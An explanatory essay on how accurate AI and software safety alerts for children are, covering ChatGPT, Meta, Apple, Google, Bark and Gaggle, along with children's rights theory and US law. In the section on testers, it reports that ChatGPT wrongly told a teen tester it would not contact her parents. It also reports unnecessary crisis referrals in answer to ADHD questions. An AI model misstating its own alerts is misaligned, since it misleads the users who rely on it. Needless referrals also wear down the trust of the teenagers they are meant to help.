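Apple's Communication Safety blurs nude images in the Messages app and in FaceTime calls, and is on by default for users under 18. In June 2026 Apple (2026) announced that the feature would also cover gore and violence in shared images and videos, starting with that autumn's software. According to GB News' *Apple unveils slew of expanded child safety features*, the existing filter works when a child receives or tries to send an image, and warns the child before they look. The analysis happens on the phone, so Apple does not receive a copy of the image.

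Apple's first design, from 2021, would also have notified parents when a child under 13 chose to view or send a nude image. Critics warned that this could reveal a child's sexuality to hostile parents or endanger children with abusive ones, and Apple dropped the notification before releasing the feature. The released version warned the child and offered ways to get help. Adults can turn on a similar filter for themselves.

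Apple's announcement includes no error rates. Blurring a harmless holiday photo by mistake does little harm, since a child can usually tell from the conversation what the photo is. But the extended filter could make more mistakes than the original, because violence is probably harder to define than nudity. A photo of a friend's gashed knee, a still from a horror film and footage of a war can all contain blood, and a 16-year-old may have good reason to watch the war footage.

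Another new Apple feature, Ask to Browse, relies on parents instead of a classifier. A child must ask a parent for permission to open a new website in the Safari browser. The parent can consider context that a classifier lacks, such as a school project on drugs. But the parent has to answer every request, and a tired parent may start approving them without reading them.

Google's Scam Detection warns phone owners, usually adults, about possible scams in calls and messages. Google released it for calls on its Pixel phones in late 2024 and for its Messages app in March 2025. On newer Pixels, a small language model called Gemini Nano processes the call on the phone. If the conversation follows the pattern of a known scam, such as a supposed bank employee urgently requesting a transfer, the phone alerts its owner with a sound, a vibration and an on-screen message. At launch, the call version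 was off by default and, when turned on, beeped to notify the other person. Google said it did not store the audio or send it to its servers.

Scam Detection ignores conversations with people in the owner's contacts, which protects privacy and should also make the warnings more accurate. Suppose that 1% of all messages are scams, and that 80% of messages come from known contacts and include no scams. Then 5% of the remaining messages are scams. A screener with 90% recall that wrongly flags 5% of harmless messages would have a precision of about 49% if it screened only the remaining messages, compared with 15% if it screened everything. However, the phone would not warn its owner about a fraudster who had taken over a contact's account.

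Google's launch announcements gave no false-alarm rate, and Google can't easily measure one in use because it never receives the conversations. It learns about a mistake only if the phone's owner reports it, and someone who loses money to a scam the phone missed may not think to report the error.

### What triggers an alert from ChatGPT

ChatGPT's alerts work only when a parent and a teenager have linked their accounts. Either can invite the other, who has to accept. The parent can then set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, switch off features such as voice and image generation, and stop OpenAI from using the teenager's chats to improve its models, which OpenAI may do by default. Either can end the link at any time. If the teenager ends it, OpenAI notifies the parent, but the alerts stop.

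OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* lists three triggers for an alert:

- Trained reviewers identify a serious concern about self-harm.
- Trained reviewers identify behaviour that may be associated with disordered eating and could signal a health concern.
- OpenAI deactivates the teenager's account over conversations about acts of violence.

People always review the first two kinds before an alert goes out, but the process for deactivated accounts may differ. OpenAI said in a July 2026 update to *家長控制簡介* (2025), the Chinese edition of its launch announcement, that the violence alerts are not meant to cover fiction, gaming, political discussion or general anger.

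The parent receives a short description of the type of concern and sometimes advice on where to find help. The alert contains no part of the conversation, and OpenAI's support staff will not provide a transcript. This protects the teenager's privacy, but the parent can't judge from the alert whether it is right and has to ask the teenager. An alert about self-harm, for example, may have been triggered by a teenager writing about a character in a novel.

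OpenAI accepts that some alerts to parents will be false alarms, and explained in *Introducing parental controls* (2025) that it would rather send one than stay silent. Adults can use a separate feature, Trusted Contact, to choose one person whom OpenAI can notify about a serious suicide concern. An adult who does this has consented to the alerts. A teenager can refuse to link accounts with a parent, but may be under a lot of pressure from the parent to accept.

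### What human reviewers can and cannot fix

In August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of restrictions and study features for users aged 13 to 17. Lauren Jonas, the company's head of youth and families, said in Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* that full-time employees review all flagged content before a parent hears about it, and that OpenAI aims to notify parents within an hour.

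Reviewers can remove many false alarms. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 linked teenagers write something in a given week that deserves an alert, and the software flags 90 of them along with 999 (1%) of the others. Without reviewers, only about 8% of the alerts would be correct. If reviewers confirm 90% of the real cases and wrongly confirm 5% of the rest, parents receive 81 correct alerts and 50 false ones, so about 62% are correct.

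But reviewers never see the ten cases the software missed, and they mistakenly dismiss another nine. They also have to read 1,089 conversations to find the 81. These figures are invented because OpenAI has not released the real ones. Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, asked in the Engadget article how many chats OpenAI flags each day, how many people review them and how long they spend on each. Those numbers would help show whether a one-hour target leaves time for careful reading. Robbie Torney, who leads AI assessments at Common Sense Media, added that teenagers in the Netherlands and Singapore express distress differently from those in the United States, so reviewers also need to know the local culture.

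Setting a threshold for alerting parents is particularly hard with eating disorders. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, pointed to a 2023 meta-analysis in which 22% of children and adolescents screened positive for disordered eating. If OpenAI alerted the parents of every such teenager, more than one in five linked families would get an alert. If it alerted parents only in the most dangerous cases, they would learn about many problems late. When Engadget asked what would trigger such an alert, OpenAI said only that any conversation indicating possible "serious self-harm" could do so.

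The alert also has to reach an adult who will help. Fitzsimmons-Craft supports the alerts because one of the most effective treatments for teenagers with eating disorders relies on their families, but she notes that some parents are unhelpful or contribute to the problem.

### Testers who posed as teenagers

Common Sense Media had already tested the alerts in November 2025. The alerts took from 24 to more than 48 hours to arrive, and some never came. In October 2026 the organisation published a much larger test, *ChatGPT for Teens*, which used more than 4,000 prompts sent before and after the August launch. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided beforehand which mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline.

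In one experiment, testers created more than a dozen free accounts with no chat history and linked each to a parent's account. They played four invented teenagers, two with eating disorders, one who was suicidal and one who was injuring herself. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and none produced an alert, although they were explicit from the first few exchanges.

The testers received four alerts in longer testing on two other accounts:

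| | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts sent | 990 | 450 |
| Prompts that called for a crisis resource | 541 | 251 |
| Alerts to the parent | 2 | 2 |
| Delay | 3 hours and 3 days | Within an hour |

Recall can't be calculated from the two alerts in 450 prompts that news reports emphasised, or even from two in 251, because a single alert can cover a whole conversation with dozens of worrying prompts. The prompts also dealt with many conditions, including some for which OpenAI does not promise alerts, and a prompt can call for a hotline number without justifying an alert to the parent. A fair recall figure would be the share of separate conversations about self-harm or disordered eating that led to an alert. Even so, neither alert was repeated when the tester raised the same subjects again, and neither gave the time of the conversation, so a parent who reads one in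 the evening can't tell whether the danger arose that morning or five minutes ago.

Common Sense Media concludes that the alerts seem to depend on a long history of sensitive chats rather than on how serious a message is. If so, a teenager who has used ChatGPT only for homework would be poorly protected in a first crisis. But there are other possible explanations. OpenAI told the organisation after the tests that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and some of the test accounts had not been linked for that long. The new accounts were also free, while those that produced alerts were paid.

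In Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026), an OpenAI representative said the company needs the delay to check the parent's identity, since it could otherwise connect a teenager to "a bad actor". That is a good reason, but parents may well link the accounts because something has just frightened them, so the first hours after linking could matter a lot. Common Sense Media replied that other test accounts had been linked for more than three hours and still produced no alerts.

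It did not give the number of explicit conversations. If there were six, a system that alerts parents in 39% of such conversations would miss all six about one time in 20. If there were twelve, a system that alerts parents in 22% would miss all twelve about as often. The experiment is therefore good evidence that parents can't rely on an alert after a first explicit conversation, but weak evidence about why no alert was sent.

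OpenAI's response also compares unfavourably with that of other products. When Common Sense Media tested mental-health apps designed for teenagers, similar disclosures led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. Those apps have far fewer users, and a larger share of them are likely to be in distress, so a quick call is less likely to be a mistake.

ChatGPT also gave at least one tester wrong information about the alerts. On a linked account registered to a 16-year-old, with notifications on, it wrote that it would not contact the parents, although the team that sends alerts could still do so. A teenager who confides in ChatGPT after reading this and then learns that her mother received an alert would have good reason to feel deceived.

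### Teenagers whom the alerts do not cover

The alerts do nothing for teenagers without a linked account. The share of crises that reach a parent is roughly:

share reaching a parent = share of teenagers linked × software's recall × share of real cases that reviewers confirm

In the invented example above, the last two terms come to 81%, so if a tenth of teenagers were linked, about 8% of crises would lead to an alert. Golin says the overwhelming majority of parents do not use such tools, partly because companies make them hard to find. Engadget also cites a Cybersafety Research Center test of 86 safety features on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, in which 51 did not work as described or were difficult to use.

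Everyone else depends on ChatGPT's own replies to direct them to help. Common Sense Media sent ChatGPT the same 201 prompts that called for a crisis resource before and after the launch. The share of replies that suggested talking to a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%, but the share that named a hotline fell from 33% to 23%. The underlying model may also have changed between the two rounds, so the launch may not have caused these differences. ChatGPT also offered crisis resources in reply to 27 of 30 questions about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), though none of the questions called for them. A single unnecessary referral is harmless, but a teenager who sees one under every message may stop reading them.

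Teenagers who register as adults may not get ChatGPT's teen restrictions. OpenAI uses a model to estimate users' ages from signals such as the subjects they discuss and the times they are active. Over seven days, testers using accounts registered to 19-year-olds sent about 1,000 prompts on puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. Some said they were 13, and ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but none of the accounts switched to the teen version.

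Teenagers with linked accounts can also get around some controls. When a parent had blocked ChatGPT at certain hours, testers could still use it by changing the time zone on their device. Parents can also schedule hours when new chats open in a tutoring mode that gives hints instead of answers, but a teenager could leave that mode by deleting "@study" from the message box.

### Alerts and summaries from Meta

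Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, is built into Instagram, Facebook and Messenger. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (July 2026) announced that parents who supervise a teenager's Instagram account would get an alert if the teenager's chat with Meta AI suggested a risk of suicide or self-harm. A separate AI system looks for clear references to self-harm, including subtle ones, and a person reviews every flagged chat. When the teenager's intent is ambiguous, Meta alerts the parent. Meta admits that this will sometimes worry parents without cause but considers it the right place to start.

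OpenAI describes its threshold as a "serious" concern, so Meta's policy should in principle catch more real cases and produce more false alarms. Nobody has published a test of both products on the same conversations, and Meta's announcement includes no error rates.

The alerts started in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and Meta promised them to supervising parents elsewhere by the end of 2026. Meta also monitors searches. It already alerted parents when a teenager repeatedly searched Instagram for suicide or self-harm terms within a short time. *Meta will now alert parents if teens 'repeatedly' search for self-harm content* (Bell, 2026) reported in late October that Meta was extending these alerts to Facebook. Requiring repeated searches should produce fewer false alarms than alerting parents after a single search, since a teenager might look up a term once after hearing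 it in a song, but it will also miss someone who finds what they wanted in one search.

Meta lets supervising parents see which topics their teenagers discuss with Meta AI, a feature it introduced in *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026). According to Digital Watch's *Meta expands parental oversight with new AI conversation insights for teens*, the software sorts the past seven days of chats into areas such as education, entertainment, and health and well-being. Parents don't see the teenager's messages or the chatbot's replies. "Health and well-being" could mean a question about protein or one about pregnancy, so parents learn very little from the summary, though it may give them a reason to start a conversation.

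Meta gives parents both alerts and summaries, while OpenAI gives them only alerts. Neither company provides full transcripts, which about half of the parents Driscoll and colleagues interviewed wanted.

Meta also has AI characters, which are chatbots with invented personalities. It explained in an update to *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (2025) that it had paused teenagers' access to them worldwide while it developed a new version with parental controls. The pause applied to people who had given a teenager's date of birth and to people who said they were adults but whose stated age Meta doubted. Blocking a whole product stops every harmful conversation with the users a company identifies correctly, but it blocks their harmless conversations too.

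### Monitoring services for parents and schools

Bark, an American company, sells parents an app that scans a child's texts, emails and social media accounts. It sends parents an alert with the worrying excerpt rather than the full history. Parents see more than they would in ChatGPT's alerts, so they may immediately recognise a joke or a song lyric, but the child loses more privacy each time the app is wrong. Bark publishes annual figures on how many children encounter subjects such as bullying and violence. These figures can't be used to check the app's accuracy because they come from its own monitoring, so any gaming talk it mistook for threats would be counted as violence.

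More public evidence is available about the systems used in schools, because American public schools often have to release records on request. Gaggle scans documents, emails and chats in students' school accounts. Its employees review what the software flags and contact the school about anything that seems serious.

In 2025 the Associated Press analysed records from the school district in Lawrence, Kansas. Gaggle had alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months, and school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including over 200 false alarms about homework. By that judgement, Gaggle's precision was a little over a third. Its reviewers had presumably passed most of these alerts, so human review does not guarantee that most alerts are right. Students write so many harmless documents that Gaggle surely flagged only a tiny share of them, but staff still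 had to handle about two false alerts for every real one.

Some of the mistakes in Lawrence were also hard to contest. Gaggle flagged photography students' work as nudity and removed the pictures from their school accounts. The students could show the pictures were harmless only because some of them had kept copies elsewhere. The district later changed the settings to reduce false alarms.

Even when software rightly flags a message for an adult's attention, most of the harm can come from how adults respond, as it did in a 2023 case in Tennessee. A 13-year-old girl made an offensive joke about killing people in a chat with friends on her school account. The software flagged it, and she was arrested that morning and spent the night in a cell. Her mother said the remark was stupid but plainly not a threat in context. Gaggle's chief executive told the Associated Press that the school should have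 treated it as a teachable moment.

In Polk County, Florida, a district with more than 100,000 students, school safety officers reported nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years. About 15% of the alerts (72) led to a student being taken for an involuntary psychiatric examination. The count does not show how many of these students were in serious danger or how many were frightened by an unnecessary trip to hospital.

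*The New York Times* described two night-time police visits in 2024 that were prompted by monitoring software. In Neosho, Missouri, a 16-year-old texted a friend from her school laptop that she planned to take an overdose. The software alerted a school counsellor, who called the police, and an officer woke the girl's mother. The girl had already taken about 15 pills and was taken to hospital. In Connecticut, the police woke a family because the software had flagged a poem that their 17-year-old daughter had written years earlier. Her mother said it was one of the worst experiences of the girl's life.

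A parent might reasonably accept many mistaken police visits in exchange for one alert that saves a life. If such an alert is worth 100 times the harm of a mistaken visit, a precision of just over 1% would be enough. A phone call from a counsellor would do less harm than a police visit, so the threshold would be even lower if a counsellor were available to call at 2 a.m.

### Why alert counts do not settle accuracy

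Schools learn about false alarms because staff look into each alert, but their records don't show when the software missed a student's despair. Common Sense Media could identify misses in its ChatGPT tests because it knew exactly what its testers had typed, but it had no large sample of ordinary teenagers' chats in which to count false alarms.

A company could look for misses by having people read a random sample of the chats its software did not flag, but this would be slow and intrusive. If one unflagged chat in 10,000 involved a crisis, reviewers would have to read about 10,000 private conversations to find one miss, and about a million to estimate reasonably well how often misses happen. Paying testers to pose as teenagers in crisis is much cheaper and invades nobody's privacy, but the result depends on how well they imitate real teenagers. In the ChatGPT test, the invented teenagers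 announced their intentions almost immediately, whereas a real teenager might hint at them for weeks.

The figures that companies publish mostly describe how often they act. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports of suspected child exploitation to the American clearing house for such reports in the first half of 2026. Meta says that it alerted emergency services to possible suicide risks more than 19,000 times in the previous year. Gaggle has claimed that it saved more than 700 students from suicide in one school year. A higher number could reflect more danger, better detection or more false alarms, and none of these totals includes the cases the company missed.

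Even a correct alert doesn't prove that the system helped. The girl in Missouri very probably benefited, because she had already taken the pills and her family was asleep. In a less urgent case, a friend might have told a teacher the next morning anyway. Researchers at the RAND Corporation reviewed school monitoring for suicide risk in 2023 and found little evidence of benefits or harms beyond individual stories like these.

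Golin wants companies to try alerts with a smaller group first and check both whether the flags are accurate and whether the teenagers end up better off. School districts are well placed to do this. A district about to buy monitoring software could choose at random which schools get it first, then compare the two groups after a year. Suicides are too rare for a single district to detect a difference, but it could compare hospital visits for self-harm, requests for counselling and contacts with the police. It should also survey students anonymously about whether they have stopped writing about their problems on school accounts, because a fall in alerts could otherwise look like an improvement in mental health.

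## How far parents may control what a child sees

Even a perfectly accurate screener would not settle how much of a child's reading a parent may control. Adults who choose a filter for themselves have agreed to it, which answers much of the charge of paternalism. Children often haven't agreed, and a six-year-old can't weigh the terms, so filtering what a child reads has to be justified by something other than consent.

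### The case for parental authority

Mill excluded children from his argument against paternalism because their judgement is still forming. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children's Rights* describes a stronger claim by the philosopher Laura Purdy. She argues that children acquire the character traits they will need to pursue their goals as adults only if adults sometimes control and discipline them. A child who could always overrule her parents might therefore become a less capable adult.

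Parents also know things about a child that no age rating reflects. A father may know that his daughter has been terrified of smoke since a fire next door, and that even a cheerful cartoon about a fire engine will keep her awake. He is also the one who will sit up with her, and the law can hold him responsible if he neglects her. It makes sense to give a lot of say to the person with the most knowledge and responsibility.

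Perhaps the best argument for parental control is that one family's choice leaves other families free to choose differently. If a government wrongly bans a film for everyone under ten, the mistake affects every young child in the country, whereas a mother who wrongly blocks it affects only her own children. Even trained labellers often disagree about what is unsuitable, so many small decisions are safer than one large one, even if parents aren't especially wise.

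However, it compares parents only with governments. The mother's choice leaves the neighbours free but restricts her own son, who at fifteen may have good reasons to object.

### The right to an open future

Feinberg's "The Child's Right to an Open Future" (1980) is the best-known account of what children can claim against their parents. He argued that adults hold some rights in trust for a child until she is old enough to use them. A two-month-old baby can't yet walk down the street, but anyone who cut off her legs would already have violated her right to do so later. By the same reasoning, parents may not settle a child's religion or career so firmly that she has no real choice left as an adult.

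It is unclear how many of a child's future options parents must keep open. Millum's *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future* distinguishes three versions of this right. The strong version protects, as far as feasible, every option an adult could permissibly choose. The moderate version protects a reasonable range of options and skills, and the weak version protects only the child's growing ability to choose. The strong version is too demanding. For example, a girl who spends every weekend practising the violin probably gives up any chance of becoming an Olympic gymnast, but her parents have not wronged her.

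Millum argues that Feinberg's reasoning leads to the strong version but fails to establish even that. The example of the baby is misleading because cutting off her legs violates her existing right not to be injured. It also takes away an ability, whereas most disputes between parents and children are about particular options. The moderate version is more plausible, but it needs a further reason for protecting one option and not another. Millum concludes in *No right to an open future* that any justified claims of this kind can rest on the child's interests or on other, less controversial rights.

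If Millum is right, a designer cannot use "an open future" to decide which pages to unblock. The idea is still useful because it suggests asking whether the child can easily make up later for what she misses now. A boy who can't watch a horror film at eight can watch it at sixteen and has lost very little. But a girl who never learns that people leave her religion may marry within it at eighteen, and reading about the alternatives at thirty will not give her the same choice.

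### What the UN Convention adds

The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child (1989), which every UN member except the United States has ratified, gives children rights to information, privacy and freedom of thought. It also recognises parents' right and duty to guide their children in line with the children's "evolving capacities", which means that children have a stronger claim to decide for themselves as they mature.

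The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child's *General comment No. 25* (2021) applies the Convention to digital technology, after a consultation with 709 children in 28 countries. Under the comment, filters may be used to keep harmful material from children but should not be used to restrict their access to information. Any restriction on expression, including a filter, should be necessary and proportionate, and children should receive an explanation they can understand. Digital surveillance should not be routine, indiscriminate or done without the child's knowledge, though for very young children it is enough that a parent knows.

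The Committee also says that monitoring by parents should be proportionate and suited to the child's capacities. It warns that careless monitoring may prevent a child from contacting a helpline or looking up a sensitive subject. Some of the children it consulted wanted more support from their parents, especially when they found their parents punitive or too restrictive.

The document advises governments on how to apply the Convention, so a teenager can't use it to make her mother switch off a filter. It also doesn't settle hard cases, because people can disagree about what is "proportionate". But it does more than Feinberg's principle to identify particular interests a filter can damage.

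### Three cases

Suppose a mother blocks a frightening cartoon for her six-year-old son. Her authority is strongest here, because he can't judge whether the cartoon will give him nightmares and will lose nothing important by waiting. If the filter blocks a harmless cartoon by mistake, he can watch another one. She should still explain the rule in simple words, but she doesn't need his agreement.

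A fifteen-year-old who reads about sexuality, or about people who have left her family's religion, has a much stronger claim to access. She is old enough to follow an argument, and the information may bear on decisions she will face soon. Her parents may tell her what they believe, take her to services and argue with her about what she reads. None of this requires them to hide the other side. They can also keep pornography from her without hiding sex education, because a rule against explicit videos doesn't stop her from learning about contraception or finding out whether other girls feel as she does.

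Parents may reply that passing on a faith is one of the most important things they do, and that a hostile website is a poor place to learn about leaving it. These are good reasons to offer better books or an honest conversation. They could also justify screening out a group that pressures teenagers to cut off their families, but not removing every sympathetic account of someone who left.

The usual case for parental authority assumes that the parent protects the child. When a teenager looks for help about abuse at home, the parent may be the abuser or may side with the abuser. The UN Committee says that privacy may be vital for such children, and that online counselling services should not need a parent's consent to help them. A filter should therefore never block a recognised helpline or report a visit to one, whatever the family's settings. Some worried and loving parents will not learn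 that their child asked for help, but reporting these visits could alert an abuser that the child is about to report the abuse.

### Excluding an idea instead of a website

Older filters were crude, which limited how much parents could control. A father could block a website or every page containing a certain word, but the ideas he objected to would still reach his daughter through a novel, a news story or a friend. With a language model, he could type "hide anything that suggests our religion might be false" or "hide stories in which gay couples are happy". The model could apply that instruction to material he has never heard of, however it is worded.

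A language model filter makes it much easier for parents to shut out a point of view than a list of blocked sites does. If the filter silently leaves out one character's doubts or one search result in ten, a child may conclude that nobody disagrees with their parents. The child is also less likely to come across an opposing view by accident.

A broad instruction will cause the model to hide things the parent didn't mean to block, without parent or child noticing. An instruction to hide "anything that suggests our religion might be false" could cover a lesson on evolution, a history of the Reformation and a classmate's question about why God allows earthquakes. Software makers could reduce the problem by showing parents twenty examples of what a new rule would hide before it takes effect. A parent who sees history homework on the list might well narrow the rule.

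Companies that make screening tools could refuse some of parents' instructions. One option is to let parents of teenagers screen for kinds of harm, such as gore, sexual images, scams or encouragement to self-harm, but not for opinions. These categories can overlap, since a post that praises extreme thinness expresses an opinion and may also be dangerous to someone with an eating disorder. But most families could tell a rule that blocks encouragement to starve from one that blocks doubts about the Bible. Parents would object that a software company shouldn't decide which of their values it will enforce. They have a point, but enforcing every instruction is also a choice, and the child bears the consequences.

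A simple safeguard is to let the child read the screening rules. A parent who would be embarrassed for a fifteen-year-old to see a rule should probably reconsider it. Seeing the rules also lets the child argue against specific ones.

### Blocking, telling the child and telling the parent

The best response to a flag depends on the child as well as the content. The table applies three responses to the cases above.

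| Case | Block the item | Warn the child | Tell the parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-year-old, frightening cartoon | Reasonable | Of little use, since he may not understand the note | Reasonable, so that the parent can watch it first |
| Fifteen-year-old, sexuality or leaving a religion | Hides ideas she has a claim to consider | Reasonable if the page is deceptive or puts pressure on her | May reveal something she isn't ready to tell them |
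| Teenager, abuse at home | May cut off help | Useful if the note gives a helpline | Dangerous if the parent is involved |

When the subject is private, alerting a parent needs a stronger justification than blocking the page, even though an alert leaves the page available. Blocking harms a child mainly by keeping information from her, and a parent can usually undo it. If software mistakenly blocks a page about being gay, a girl can read it elsewhere or ask for access. But if the software sends her father an alert that she was reading the page, nobody can undo the disclosure.

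Warnings respect a teenager's judgement best, but some dangers are too urgent for a warning alone. If a stranger has arranged to meet a thirteen-year-old tonight, telling a parent is clearly right. Software could reserve alerts for immediate danger and let the teenager name a second adult, such as an aunt, who receives any alert that involves a parent. A model will sometimes miss a parent's involvement, especially if the child only hints at it, so it should respond to a vague message about being afraid at home by offering help before reporting anything.

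### Control that loosens with age

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that children should acquire rights in stages, because some decisions require more maturity than others. It adds that the stages should be consistent, so a society that lets a young person make one decision should not deny her another that takes the same ability or less. For example, if a sixteen-year-old may consent to medical treatment, it is odd for a filter to stop her from reading about it.

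A filter could loosen as the child gets older. It might block unsuitable videos for a seven-year-old, block them with an explanation for a ten-year-old, and mostly give warnings to a fourteen-year-old, with alerts only for serious danger. At sixteen or so, the teenager could take over most of the settings. Each restriction could also expire on the child's birthday unless the parent renewed it, so that a rule made for a nine-year-old would not still apply at fifteen just because everyone forgot about it.

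Age is a rough guide to maturity, since some twelve-year-olds reason better than some sixteen-year-olds. But the Encyclopedia points out that tests of each child's maturity would be hard to agree on, could be biased and would be open to misuse. A parent who sets the test would also have an interest in the result. Default restrictions based on age, which parents can relax early but need a reason to extend, seem more workable.

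Loosening control also gives children practice making choices. Defenders of children's liberation argue that denying young people choices can keep them immature, and that adults then use this immaturity as a reason to keep denying them choices. The argument seems overstated for a four-year-old but quite persuasive for a seventeen-year-old. If a filter hides every scam from her until she turns eighteen, she will have had no practice recognizing them by the time she manages her own bank account as an adult.

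### Friends whose messages the software reads

Even when a child and her parents agree to monitoring, her friends have not agreed to it. A boy who writes to her about his depression may trust her but not her mother, and he may not know that software scans their conversation.

Modest use of monitoring can expose a large share of group chats. Suppose that one teenager in ten has software that reads incoming messages. In a chat with nine other people, the probability that at least one of them has it is:

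1 − 0.9⁹, or about 61%

This assumes that monitored teenagers are spread evenly, which they are not, but it shows how easily one family's decision affects others. The argument that parents' choices leave other families free is therefore weaker for messages than for films.

Monitoring software can be designed to intrude less on the privacy of a child's friends. It could look for signs of distress only in the monitored child's own messages, and check incoming messages only for threats to that child, such as grooming or blackmail. An alert could describe the danger without quoting or naming a friend. The chat could also show a small sign that someone in it uses monitoring software, as Google's Scam Detection beeps during a call. The sign would also warn predators, some of whom would move to another app, but friends would at least know that a parent might be reading.

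Running the software on the child's phone would not protect the depressed boy if the phone then sent his words to his friend's mother.

### Children whose parents do not act

If protection depends on parents, children with busy or uninterested parents get less of it. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) cites survey figures showing that only about 47% of parents made full use of the controls on their children's smartphones. About a quarter used controls on apps for short public posts, and about a fifth used them on chat apps. Some parents had to ask their children to help set up the controls.

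Low use of parental controls isn't always a sign of neglect. In one of the surveys Lueks and colleagues cite, 60% of parents who used no controls said they trusted their child to make good decisions online. Some of them are surely right, and a child whose parents talk with her may be safer than one whose parents installed a filter and forgot about it. Lueks and colleagues also cite an internal Meta study of 1,000 teenagers and their parents, which found that supervision tools had little measurable effect on compulsive social media use.

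Parents can also create inequality by controlling too much. Lueks and colleagues warn that parental controls may harm LGBTQ children who want support without their parents' knowledge. Persuading more parents to use controls would help some unprotected children but could make things worse for children like these.

Defaults can help both children whose parents set few controls and children whose parents block too much. Apple already blurs nude images for under-18s by default, and phones could also keep health information and helplines available whatever the parent chooses. Parents would still control most other content. Families would depend more on the company's judgement because it would write the default rules, but children of the least active parents would have some protection.

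### Filters in the American courts

American courts have mostly considered household filters when judging laws that restrict websites. The Child Online Protection Act of 1998 set fines and up to six months in prison for commercial publishers who let minors see sexual material that was legal for adults but harmful to minors. Publishers had a defense if they could show that they had asked for a credit card or other proof of age.

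In *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004), the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to keep the law on hold. Its strict test required the government to show that no less restrictive measure would work as well, and the government had not shown that filters would be less effective. Justice Anthony Kennedy reasoned that a filter restricts what one household receives, while the law restricted what publishers could offer to everyone. With filters, adults without children would not have to identify themselves, and parents could also block foreign websites that American prosecutors couldn't reach. Kennedy acknowledged that filters block some harmless material and miss some harmful material. Justice Stephen Breyer answered in dissent that filters already existed and had not solved the problem, partly because parents have to buy and install them.

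The Court had already faced this difficulty in *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000), a case about sexual content on cable television. Fewer than one subscriber in 200 had asked the cable company to block the channels, but the Court refused to assume that parents would fail to act if they knew they could. That approach is a sensible way to protect adults' speech but a weak guide to what parents will do, given how few use some controls today.

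*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) reduced the legal importance of filters. Texas had required commercial websites to check visitors' ages if more than a third of their material was sexual and harmful to minors. The Supreme Court upheld the law 6–3 under a more lenient test, which asks whether a law serves an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. This test doesn't require the least restrictive measure, so Texas could require age checks even if filters might have worked. The majority left *Ashcroft* in place, treating the law in that case as a ban on speech and the Texas law as a way of enforcing an age limit that burdened adults only incidentally.

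The ruling concerned sexual material that states may already keep from minors, so it gives much less support to age checks for violent games or articles about leaving a religion. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court struck down a ban on selling violent games to minors and held that states have no general power to restrict the ideas children encounter. These rulings limit governments, not parents, so a fifteen-year-old can't use the First Amendment to challenge her mother's filter.

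### Sammy's Law

Apps such as Bark can warn parents only about accounts the apps can read, and large social networks don't have to give them access. The U.S. Senate's *Sammy's Law* (2026) would require these networks to build a connection that lets approved safety software read what a child sends and receives, and manage the child's settings. It would cover networks with more than 100 million monthly users or $1 billion in annual revenue that let children share content with people they know only through the service.

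Sammy's Law is named after Sammy Chapman, a 16-year-old who died after a dealer contacted him on social media and delivered pills containing fentanyl. *Britt pushes bipartisan Sammy's Law to give parents new online safety tools* (Knowles, 2026) quotes Sammy's father as saying that his son would still be alive if the law had been in place. The office of Representative Wasserman Schultz, a sponsor in the House, gives the example of a parent who receives an alert about suicidal messages and can get help immediately. Bark also supports the bill, which would give the company access to more accounts.

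The Senate text of the bill, which news reports usually describe as a tool for parents, gives teenagers a surprising amount of control. A parent can authorise the software only for a child under 13. From 13 to 16, only the child can authorise it, so Sammy Chapman would have had to agree to the monitoring himself. This rule fits the idea of evolving capacities well, but parents can press a teenager to agree, and the teenagers most at risk may be the least willing.

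The software could disclose to a parent only what a reasonable parent would need to understand that the child faces one of 14 listed problems, or is at foreseeable risk of one. The list includes suicide, eating disorders, drug abuse, fraud, sexual abuse, anxiety and depression, but not sexuality or religion. A message from a girl who is anxious about telling her parents she is gay could therefore fall within the rule, and a careless alert would reveal her sexuality to them.

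The bill also doesn't adequately protect children whose parents are the danger. A company that reports a threat to the police or a child-protection agency must normally inform whoever authorised the software, unless doing so would put the child at risk of serious harm. The bill makes no such exception for alerts to parents. These alerts are optional, so a responsible company could withhold one, but the bill doesn't stop a careless company from telling an abusive father what his daughter wrote about him.

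The main criticism of the House version comes from Gardner and Inserra (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. In *Sammy's Law*, they like its reliance on families and prefer it to widespread age checks. But they expect companies to report too many children to the police, because a company that doesn't report a message could be sued if someone later gets hurt. They would send such warnings only to parents, which might prevent some needless arrests but would be the wrong choice when a parent is the threat.

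They also object that the software would read messages from friends who expected privacy. The Senate version lets a network keep its messages encrypted but requires it to let the child or parent add the safety company as a recipient. Gardner and Inserra fear that the government could then obtain from the safety company what it can't get from the network, and that hackers would have another target. The Senate version reduces these risks by banning the sale of data, requiring safety companies to delete most of it within five days, and making them register with the Federal Trade Commission and undergo yearly audits. Deleting data quickly limits what a thief can steal later, but it doesn't stop someone from intercepting new messages.

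None of these safeguards deals with accuracy. The audits cover a company's registration conditions and any material changes to its service, but the bill doesn't require anyone to measure or publish false alarms or misses. So parents could choose between several approved products without learning which one mistakes song lyrics for threats. The bill would be better if it required every product to be tested on the same set of realistic conversations.

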